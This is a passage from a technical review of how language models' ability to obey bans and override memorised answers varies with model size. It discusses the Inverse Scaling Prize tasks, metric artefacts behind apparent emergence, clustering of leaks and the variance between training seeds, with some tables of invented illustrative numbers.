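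OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model. They also come from different generations, so even if "nano" means small, the gap between them could be due to improvements in training. The benchmark includes a few models of known size, and their scores don't rise consistently with size. On documents with outlines, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.76 and the larger Qwen3-32B scored 0.69. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.94, and Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion, scored 0.86. The models in each pair come from different developers, so these results aren't evidence against an effect of size either.

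Very few of the requirements are prohibitions. A ban on a word is just one of the options in one of the nine types of requirement. GPT-5 nano's score also fell more steeply with the number of requirements that another language model had to judge, mostly about content, than with the number that a program could check, which include the word bans. (The judge is fairly lenient. In a check against human ratings, it accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected.)

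The last column of the table is the most relevant to ordinary prohibitions. Its tasks had no outline, and every requirement applied to the whole reply, as a ban on a word normally does. The two models had the same average score on these tasks.

Vasileva reports results for individual types of instruction, and bans turn out to suffer less than most when a prompt contains many instructions. The table compares how often models followed an instruction on its own with how often they followed it across all prompts, which had between one and twelve instructions:

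| Instruction | Alone | Across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |
| Avoid digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

If bans are the instructions that a crowded prompt affects least, a model that handles crowded prompts well may just be good at keeping track of paragraphs rather than at inhibitory control. But most of the forbidden words were ones the models were unlikely to use anyway, and crowding might have more effect on a ban on a word they were likely to use.

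Comparing different sizes of one model family would be more informative, but few such results exist for forbidden words. Vasileva's benchmark includes one suitable pair, Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger model followed 46.4% of all instructions, compared with 44.6% for the smaller one. It followed every instruction in a prompt 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6%. Having nearly six times as many parameters made almost no difference, but most of these instructions weren't bans, and the comparison doesn't cover models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

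### Whether inhibition is one ability in models

If all these tasks measured a single ability, researchers could combine them into one score and plot it against size. *CogBattery* provides a test of this. It sorts the 13 tasks into five groups based on the psychology literature, with Stroop, flanker and go/no-go under "cognitive control". If the tasks in each group do share an ability, a model's Stroop and flanker scores should help predict its go/no-go score beyond what its overall performance predicts.

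The researchers left out one family of models at a time and predicted its scores from the other families. The baseline prediction used only a general performance score based on the other 12 tasks. Adding the scores from tasks in the same psychological group reduced the error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so there may have been no improvement. They then tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of these groupings predicted at least as well as the psychological one.

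The test could detect groups in simulated data. When those groups were about as distinct as in one of the human samples, the psychological grouping was among the best 5% in 97 of 100 runs. But the test evaluates all five groups at once, so it could miss a real cognitive-control group if the other groups were meaningless. It also uses overall performance, which for Stroop means the average of congruent and incongruent accuracy. When the researchers used measures such as interference and false alarms instead, the groups still didn't improve the predictions.

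However, general performance, measured by the score that best summarized all 13 tasks, had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Stroop accuracy also correlated more strongly with digit span, a test of repeating numbers, in models (0.44) than in people (0.06). Larger models may therefore do better on the Stroop task for the same reasons that they do better on memory tasks. A study of inhibition should include a task such as digit span to see whether any improvement in inhibition goes beyond the improvement in general performance.

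Testing models on only one task can mislead about how they do on another, even when both tasks measure the same kind of error, responding when no response is due. The nine largest models never wrote PRESS at the wrong time in go/no-go. But in a memory task where they had to say whether a letter matched the one two places earlier, they wrongly reported a match more often than people did, by 35 percentage points.

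Models can also follow one ban and break another. Vasileva included prompts with contradictory instructions, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When told to avoid digits but write numbers with a given sum, they avoided digits 91% of the time and never produced the sum. These prompts measure which instruction a model gives up rather than how well it can follow each one, but the results still differ enough that a study should report each kind of ban separately before averaging them.

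## Why larger models sometimes fail more at overriding a learned answer

The nine largest models in *CogBattery* made no errors on no-go trials, but on some other tasks larger models have failed more often than smaller ones. Suppose a model is told to write a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". A large model almost certainly knows the proverb well enough to favor "fonder", while a small one may not.

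Increasing model size has two opposing effects. A larger model has usually memorised more text and assigns it higher probability, which raises P0. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which a tenfold increase in size led models to memorise roughly 19% more of their training data. But a larger model is usually better at following the prompt, which raises suppression strength. As models get larger, the failure rate can rise, fall or change direction, depending on whether P0 or suppression strength grows faster.

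### How two steady trends can produce a reversal

By definition, logit(P1) equals logit(P0) minus suppression strength. The table applies this to five invented models:

| Parameters | P0 | logit(P0) | Suppression strength | logit(P1) | Failure rate (P1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | −0.85 | 0.5 | −1.35 | 21% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 0.41 | 0.8 | −0.39 | 40% |
| 16 billion | 80% | 1.39 | 1.5 | −0.11 | 47% |
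| 64 billion | 88% | 1.99 | 3.0 | −1.01 | 27% |
| 256 billion | 92% | 2.44 | 5.3 | −2.86 | 5% |

P0 and suppression strength both rise smoothly with model size, but the failure rate more than doubles and then drops well below where it started. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters, failures increase because the log-odds of the learned answer rise by 1.25 and suppression strength rises by only 0.3. Between 16 and 64 billion, the log-odds rise by 0.6 and suppression strength rises by 1.5, so failures decrease.

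The curve can also turn the other way. If suppression strength grew quickly at first and then levelled off while P0 kept rising, failures would fall and then rise. (Mixing easy and hard questions in one test can produce a U-shape too.)

A researcher who knew only the first three failure rates would probably expect the fourth to be around 50%. With P0 and suppression strength for the same three models, the researcher could partly anticipate the reversal, because logit(P0) is rising more and more slowly while suppression strength is rising faster and faster. Such a reversal may therefore be predictable, in which case it isn't emergent. This doesn't show that real models behave this way, since the equation holds whatever the cause.

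### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Entrants had to show results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the organisers then tried the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case an entry exploited a quirk of GPT-3. The models ranged from 1.6 million to 280 billion parameters. They date from 2022 or earlier and most were base models, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

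Five of the winning tasks come close to testing suppression:

| Task | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer | Trend as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy | fonder | Steadily worse in most series |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π? | 4 | 3 | Noisy, but the largest model did worse than the smallest in every series |
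| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios" | prios | priors | Worse, then a partial recovery in several series |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly: A, B, A, B, A, | A | B | Close to zero at almost every size |
| NeQA | A beagle is not a type of: dog or pigeon? | pigeon | dog | Near chance, then below it |

People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. The scoring compared the probabilities each model gave the two options instead of having it write an answer, so guessing would score 50%.

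Memo Trap had the most consistent trend. Even GPT-4, which the organisers added later, scored below chance on it and below every GPT-3 model. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar trend in programming. When a prompt swapped the names of two Python functions, large models preferred code that used the names in the usual way, which the swap had made incorrect.

NeQA is the weakest of the five as a test of suppression. Small models scored near 50% because they couldn't handle the multiple-choice format. Larger models handled the format but answered as if the "not" were missing, so they scored below chance. This looks like the comprehension problem that permissive control trials are meant to detect, and a model could have it even if it had no trouble holding back an answer.

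Post-training had mixed effects. On Resisting Correction, performance declined more steeply with size in Anthropic's models trained on human preferences and in OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3 than in base models. On NeQA, the fine-tuned GPT-3 series got worse and then recovered as size increased. Few larger models scored above zero on Pattern Match Suppression, but some of those that did were from this series.

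The contest was set up to find inverse scaling, so its results can't show how common inverse scaling is. Two studies suggest that it is rare in ordinary benchmarks, though neither tested suppression. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared larger and smaller models from the same families on questions about images, and found inverse scaling in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems, or 7.7%.

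### Two explanations, neither of them tested

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on Memo Trap, Redefine and Resisting Correction to a "strong prior". The prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, and larger models seem to rely more on what they learned.

McKenzie and colleagues propose that NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression each contain an easier "distractor task", such as answering the question without the negation or continuing the pattern. In this explanation, small models can do neither task and guess, while medium-sized models can do only the easier one and so give the wrong answer. A still larger model might manage the real task, so performance could recover. McKenzie and colleagues found it harder to predict what would happen on the strong-prior tasks, because larger models might learn when to trust the prompt, or their learned answers might keep getting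 stronger.

The scores can't confirm the first explanation because they don't include P0. To measure it on Memo Trap, a researcher would give the model "Absence makes the heart grow" with no instruction and record the probabilities of "fonder" and "heavy". Without that measurement, a drop in accuracy could come from a higher P0, weaker suppression, or both.

The instruction in Memo Trap also names the right answer, such as "heavy", which ought to help. In the experiments by Kukreja and colleagues, naming a random word raised its odds more in larger models. If the same is true of "heavy", the prompt helped larger models more, yet they still did worse on Memo Trap.

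### Partial recoveries in PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same prompts to Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Accuracy fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. For the five tasks closest to suppression, the accuracies were:

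| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |

Wei and colleagues classify Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and NeQA as U-shaped, but on all five tasks the largest model scored below the smallest. That doesn't always mean the smallest model had better control. Its 54.6% on Memo Trap is close to guessing, but its 92.6% on Resisting Correction is more impressive because it usually copied the error, as the task requires.

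The 1-billion-parameter model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the other three, so the drop between 1 and 8 billion parameters could be an effect of data. Among the three models with the same amount of data, accuracy rises steadily on Resisting Correction and falls steadily on Redefine. Memo Trap drops by only 2.5 points before recovering, which could be chance with 936 questions. NeQA, the task that may not test suppression, is the only one of the five with a clear U-shape among these three models.

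The prompt mattered at least as much as size. On four tasks, performance was still getting worse as models grew, but adding one worked example to the prompt made the scaling curves U-shaped or flat. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model's score rose from 0.1% to 24.4% when each question came with a randomly chosen example, but only to 0.2% when every question came with the same one.

Explaining the reasoning in the example helped more. The largest model's accuracy on NeQA was 61.7% with a fixed example and 89.0% when that example included the reasoning. On Memo Trap, its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.5%. The smallest model's accuracy on Memo Trap dropped from 55.1% to 4.5%. However, the models in this experiment had to write out their reasoning and answer, and a program looked for an exact match, so a model that couldn't produce the required text would fail even if it had good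 inhibitory control.

Wei and colleagues call the distractor explanation speculative and did not test it. They add that testing a model on the easier task alone wouldn't show whether the explanation is correct, because the two tasks may interact.

### Flipped labels and learning from examples

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Before each question, they showed models 32 examples with swapped labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative" and negative ones marked "positive". A model that follows the examples should call a glowing review "negative", even though it learned in training that such reviews are positive.

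The researchers scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that perfectly followed examples with swapped labels would score 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% when all the labels were swapped, so it followed the swapped labels 77.5% of the time. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy changed much less and often didn't fall below 50%.

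Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that overriding learned meanings is an emergent ability of large models, but they have little evidence for a threshold. Accuracy fell only to roughly chance in all the GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, so the researchers count them all as "small". The finding that small models can't override their training is therefore partly true by definition. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of text-davinci-002. The cleanest comparison is between the three PaLM models, which had the same training data, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual change.

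The task also tests more than inhibition, because the model isn't told that the labels are swapped and has to work out the new rule from the examples. If it can't, it will fall back on the usual meanings, which will look like a failure to suppress them.

A second experiment helps to separate these. Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the unrelated words "foo" and "bar", so the model had a rule to learn but no familiar label to override. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it only at 540 billion. If the two smaller models failed to follow swapped labels on that task, that wouldn't be evidence of poor inhibition, because they hadn't learned the rule even without a conflict. Film reviews are a fairer test of inhibition because small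 models could learn the "foo" and "bar" labels there.

Partial learning also limits how far accuracy can fall when the labels are swapped. Suppose a model gets 60% right with "foo" and "bar". If it knows the rule on some questions and guesses on the rest, it knows the rule on only 20% of them. Even if it always followed the swapped rule on those questions and guessed on the others, its accuracy against the original labels would be 40%. A model with the same control that learned the rule better would score much lower and appear to have better inhibition.

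Instruction tuning made PaLM models better at learning a rule from examples but worse at overriding a learned answer. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat its base version by 9.6 points. When the labels were swapped, a model that followed the examples would score below chance against the original labels. Base models could do this, but no instruction-tuned PaLM model did. Poor learning can't explain that failure, so it is the best evidence in the study that stronger learned associations are harder to override.

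The number of examples may explain some of the contrast with Memo Trap, where the model gets a single instruction. When McKenzie and colleagues added up to 72 examples to the Prize tasks, most trends improved, including the trend on Pattern Match Suppression. Examples raised the scores of Anthropic's models on Memo Trap and of Gopher on Redefine, but accuracy still declined at the largest sizes.

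### Getting worse during pretraining

If larger models fail because they have learned the tempting answer better, training a model of fixed size for longer might also make it fail more. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities*, tested this on the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They took eight snapshots of each model, from 4 billion training tokens to the full 300 billion, and regressed accuracy on model size, amount of training and their interaction.

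| Task | Larger models | More training | Does size change the effect of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Worse | Worse | Yes, larger models decline faster |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Worse | Worse | Yes, larger models decline faster |
| Resisting Correction | Better | Better | Not clearly |
| Redefine | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not clearly |
| NeQA | No clear effect | No clear effect | Yes, in favour of larger models |

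The Memo Trap results fit the strong-prior explanation well, since larger models memorise more and longer training gives them more opportunity to do so. Resisting Correction mostly showed the opposite trend, but the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training. A straight-line regression would miss a change confined to one model. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that this decline may be emergent inverse scaling, and that checking this would require larger models.

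Each size had only one training run, so a late drop could be specific to that run. The regression also treats the 64 results as independent, although they come from only eight models, so the trends probably look more certain than they are.

McKenzie and colleagues followed Anthropic's base models through training as well. On Memo Trap, accuracy in the large models first rose and then fell. On Pattern Match Suppression, it dropped sharply after about a billion tokens in every model but the smallest, which dropped later. The largest model changed direction twice on Resisting Correction, getting worse, then better, then worse again by the end. (On a different task, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) attributes a dip during training to copying that outruns a still weak suppression.)

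### Retests on newer models

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea behind Redefine by giving new values to well-known physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models still did worse, and they were also more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or answer format affected the results but didn't stop models from reverting to the memorised values. This is the most recent evidence here that size itself can hurt performance, but the paper first appeared in February 2025, so its findings may not hold for 2026 models.

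Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of the original Prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. They varied reasoning length rather than model size, and accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning. All three models improved on Resisting Correction and stayed about level on NeQA. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression.

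Memo Trap was the exception. The two OpenAI models improved with longer reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning turned on, then held steady as the reasoning got longer. While reasoning, a model can notice the instruction again, but it can also write out the famous version first. Gema and colleagues don't establish whether either of these explains the difference.

Neither retest shows how performance on the original tasks changes with size within a current model family. An open family such as Qwen3 would be suitable for testing this. The Prize questions have been public for years and may be in newer models' training data, so the test would need new proverbs and definitions.

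## When a sharp fall in failures comes from the scoring

The way a researcher turns replies into scores can make failures fall sharply even when each model in a family is only modestly better than the last. For example, the smaller models might break a ban in nearly every reply while the largest breaks it in one reply out of ten, which looks like the threshold pattern that could count as emergence.

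Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), make this argument about emergent abilities in general. They start from the finding that a model's error on individual tokens usually falls smoothly as the model grows. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a task requires all L tokens of the answer to be right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

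With five tokens, raising p from 50% to 70% increases accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising it to 90% increases accuracy to 59%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues call accuracy a nonlinear metric for this reason. Other metrics are discontinuous. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets full credit if the right option has the highest probability and no credit if it comes a close second, so a tiny change in probability can change the score by a whole point or not at all.

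"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden improvements come from the scoring. It used four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact accuracy seemed to jump with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With enough additional test questions, even the smallest model's exact accuracy was above chance, so part of the jump had come from tests too small to detect rare successes.

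Many claims of emergence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of about 220 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had marked in it appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. Chance may account for some of the others. With around 40 metrics and 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations of task, metric and family, and scores will jump by luck in a few of them. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, not that language models can't have them.

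### A hundred chances to slip

A ban on a word in a long text usually has an all-or-nothing score too. Suppose an essay has n places where the forbidden word would fit, and the model uses it at each of them with probability q. The reply fails if this happens even once, so

failure rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The rows below could be five models of increasing size, each leaking the word about a third as often as the one before:

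| Leak rate (q) | Failures with 10 opportunities | With 100 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

With 100 opportunities, the first threefold improvement lowers the failure rate by only five percentage points, and the next two lower it by 32 and 37. When all five models are plotted, the decline is spread over several models. But a researcher who tested only the first, second and fifth models would see failure rates of 100%, 95% and 10%, and could easily report that inhibitory control had emerged.

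The model size at which failures drop depends on the length of the text. With 10 opportunities to slip, the drop is well under way in the second model, and with 1,000 it has hardly begun in the fourth. One check is to repeat the test with shorter and longer replies. If the drop moves to smaller models when replies are shorter, it probably happens because chances to slip add up over a reply. A sudden change in the leak rate itself would appear at the same model size regardless of length, except where failures are already close to 0% or 100%.

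Counting leaks per opportunity is better still, and it is easy with lipograms, where every word is an opportunity. Vasileva's lipogram results show many failures but nearly perfect partial credit, which is what a low leak rate would produce in a long text. For a banned word, the researcher can compare how often it appears per thousand words with and without the ban.

The score can jump even when the answer is a single word and the model has only one chance to fail. Suppose a model has to name the capital of France without saying "Paris", and the only other answer with any probability is "Lutetia". In four models of increasing size, the probability of "Paris" under the ban is 60%, 52%, 44% and 36%. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the first two models fail every time and the last two never do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which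 a test compares a continuous score with a fixed threshold, and recommends checking the continuous score before claiming emergence. For a ban, that score is P1 or suppression strength.

### When leaks cluster

The formula assumes that the chance of a leak is the same at every opportunity and that one leak doesn't affect the next. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding assumption about tokens is false, but use it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. It is probably false for bans too. Writing "violin" once can make a model more likely to write it again, because the word is now in the model's own text. Some replies may also ignore the ban throughout.

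Clustering can make an enormous difference. In each row below, the model leaks the word at 1% of opportunities and each reply has 100 opportunities, so there is one leak per reply on average:

| How the leaks occur | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every reply | 100% |
| Independently | 63% |
| In bursts of ten | 10% |
| A hundred at a time, in replies that ignore the ban throughout | 1% |

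In the last row, the failure rate equals the leak rate, so if one falls smoothly, the other does too. If leaks cluster this strongly in every model, the number of chances to slip can't explain a sharp fall in failures.

Clustering can also mislead by lowering the failure rate without reducing the number of forbidden words. If a larger model produces as many forbidden words as a smaller one but in bursts of ten, its failure rate will be 10% instead of 63%. Users may benefit from getting more clean replies, but the model isn't holding the word back more often.

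The number of leaks in each reply shows whether leaks are independent or clustered. If they are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, about 37% of replies should have none, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more. More clean replies than this, along with a few that contain ten leaks, indicate clustering. This check works best on replies to one prompt at a time, because mixing easy and hard prompts also produces extra clean replies.

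### A tipping point that survives continuous scoring

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures.

One of the studies it cites is by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on 12 benchmarks. They then plotted the scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. (A loss of 2.2 means that the right token gets a probability of about 11%, as a geometric average.)

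On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese. On these, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures to check whether the metric was responsible. The probability of the right option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities (lower is better), had started improving earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the exam. With four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without getting better at picking the right option. The models' Brier scores were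 no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to 2.2.

Du and colleagues have a good reply to the simplest version of the metric argument, because they show that a continuous metric can mislead too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest of those models did better than chance, although this depends on their guess about how the scores were normalised.

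The ability was absent and then present, as emergence requires, but scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the change was less sudden than "tipping point" suggests. The tipping point isn't tied to a particular model size, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so it doesn't apply to other model families.

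The same check for suppression would plot it against pretraining loss for base models of several sizes, at several points in training. The measure has to exclude the kind of progress that Du and colleagues found in the Brier score. If the probability of "Paris" under a ban falls as the loss falls, the model may only have started to spread its probability over more answers. The right measure is therefore the effect of forbidding, which compares the ban with a neutral mention. A tipping point would be a loss above which this effect is zero in models of every size, and below which it grows.

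### Measuring very rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) agree that ordinary tests miss small improvements but object to changing the metric, because a smooth score for nearly correct programs is little help in predicting when a model will write programs that work. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the all-or-nothing score and samples answers to each question until one or two are right, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If r successes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

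They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Some success rates were around 1 in 100,000, which a normal test would record as zero, and they rose steadily with size. If the loss on each token falls smoothly, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. A plot of ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln(N) is then a straight line. Using only the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a version of this method that fits each question separately predicted that the largest model would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems. The true figure was 5.990%. The prediction for a puzzle about film titles was worse, at 0.31% against a true 0.26%.

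The same plot is useful for bans because it removes the effect of length. If leaks are independent, the share of clean replies is S = (1 − q)^n, so

ln(−ln S) = ln(n) + ln(−ln(1 − q))

Changing the number of opportunities only moves the whole curve up or down. For the five invented models with 100 opportunities, −ln S is 10.5, 3.0, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. It falls by a factor of about three from each model to the next, as the leak rate does, so the apparent cliff disappears.

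But Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, and on five of them the line bent. Success grew faster and faster relative to the formula as the models got larger, which they call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models produced no successes, so there were too few points to judge.

Having to get several steps right can't explain this. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the chance of completing all of them improves more and more slowly by this measure, because the hardest step comes to limit the model. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that could solve the task, and that the best one determines the result. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster with size would eventually become the best one and bend the curve.

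They tested this idea only by checking that it fits the curves, and they fitted the accelerating curves after seeing the results. They used 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters. The result still shows that the metric argument is incomplete, because growth can accelerate even when the test can detect very rare successes.

To run this check on a banned word, a researcher would sample each small model until it produced a clean reply. If a reply has 100 independent opportunities to use the word and the model uses it at 10% of them, that takes about 38,000 replies on average, so shorter texts are more practical. Replies that avoid the word by refusing or changing the subject shouldn't count. Hu and colleagues removed film titles such as "It" for a similar reason, because a model can produce them by accident. For large models that rarely fail, the researcher would sample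 until the first failure instead. If the line on the plot got steeper with size, inhibitory control would be improving faster than a smooth fall in error predicts.

### When the jump depends on the training run

Researchers usually test one model of each size, so a curve can also jump by chance. A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used 200 seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

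At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once successful models became the majority. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave nearly straight curves and others gave sudden jumps. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so it was not an artefact of exact-match scoring.

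No model with fewer than three layers learned to handle longer numbers, whatever the seed. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs at that size still failed, so a study with one run per size would probably have put the size threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 with random values and retrained the model 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or better. In the smaller model, the loss on the exam questions also formed two groups, but the loss on the training text did not. This experiment mostly tests whether models relearned to answer in the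 right format, so it is weak evidence about harder abilities.

Suppose something similar happened with bans. In this invented example, a training run either produces a model that breaks a ban 10% of the time or one that breaks it 70% of the time, and larger models are more likely to turn out well:

| | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that turn out well | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
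| Average failure rate | 58% | 46% | 34% | 22% |
| Most common failure rate | 70% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The average improves by exactly 12 points with each increase in size. But a researcher with one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a perfect threshold, in which every model up to a certain size fails 70% of the time and every larger one fails 10%. The researcher also has a 39% chance of seeing at least one model do worse than a smaller one, which looks like inverse scaling. Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes in which larger models did worse on average at a counting task, even though the successful runs kept improving.

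Training several models of each size with different seeds would show whether their failure rates form two groups. This is too expensive for large models, but repeating only the post-training, where most models learn to follow instructions such as bans, costs much less. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same dependence on seeds in the Pythia models. It also reports sudden rises in the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure.

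### Opposite trends that cancel out

A drop in failures looks sudden partly because the failure rate was flat before it, but an average can stay flat while results improve on some questions and worsen on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on multiple-choice benchmarks and sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then recovered, while performance on the easiest got better, then worse, then better again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time, which is about when the overall score began to rise sharply.

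One of the hard questions uses a negation, asking where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave this option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four. They gave 29% to the option that would be right without "doesn't". This resembles the NeQA task from the Inverse Scaling Prize.

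Wu and Lo used a continuous measure throughout, based on the probability of the right option. It smoothed out the jump on a set of questions about Persian, but scores on arithmetic and the MMLU exam still rose sharply.

Their way of sorting questions may have produced part of the pattern. If the smallest models guess and somewhat larger ones develop arbitrary preferences between the options, the questions on which those preferences happen to be wrong will end up in the hard group. Performance on that group will then seem to get worse with size, and performance on the easy group will seem to get better. A test of bans can avoid this by sorting questions by P0, which the researcher measures without the ban. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

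| Failure rate | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion | 256 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with low P0 | 34% | 22% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Questions with high P0 | 50% | 62% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| All questions | 42% | 42% | 42% | 36% | 24% |

The bottom row for the first three models gives no reason to expect an improvement. There is some sign of one in the middle row, where the increase in failures on the harder questions slows from 12 points to 4.

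Wu and Lo used this idea for forecasting. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump, and averaged the two. On the three benchmarks they tried, this average predicted the rise in accuracy better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to all the questions. However, they had located the jump by eye before deciding which models came before it, so this was not fully a forecast.

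More flexible methods can predict accuracy better than the standard S-shaped curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict how accuracy would change on 66 tasks, some of which improved with scale while others levelled off or got worse. The network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the S-shaped curve. A fall in failures may therefore be predictable even when a simple curve doesn't predict it.

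### When a smooth decline matters anyway

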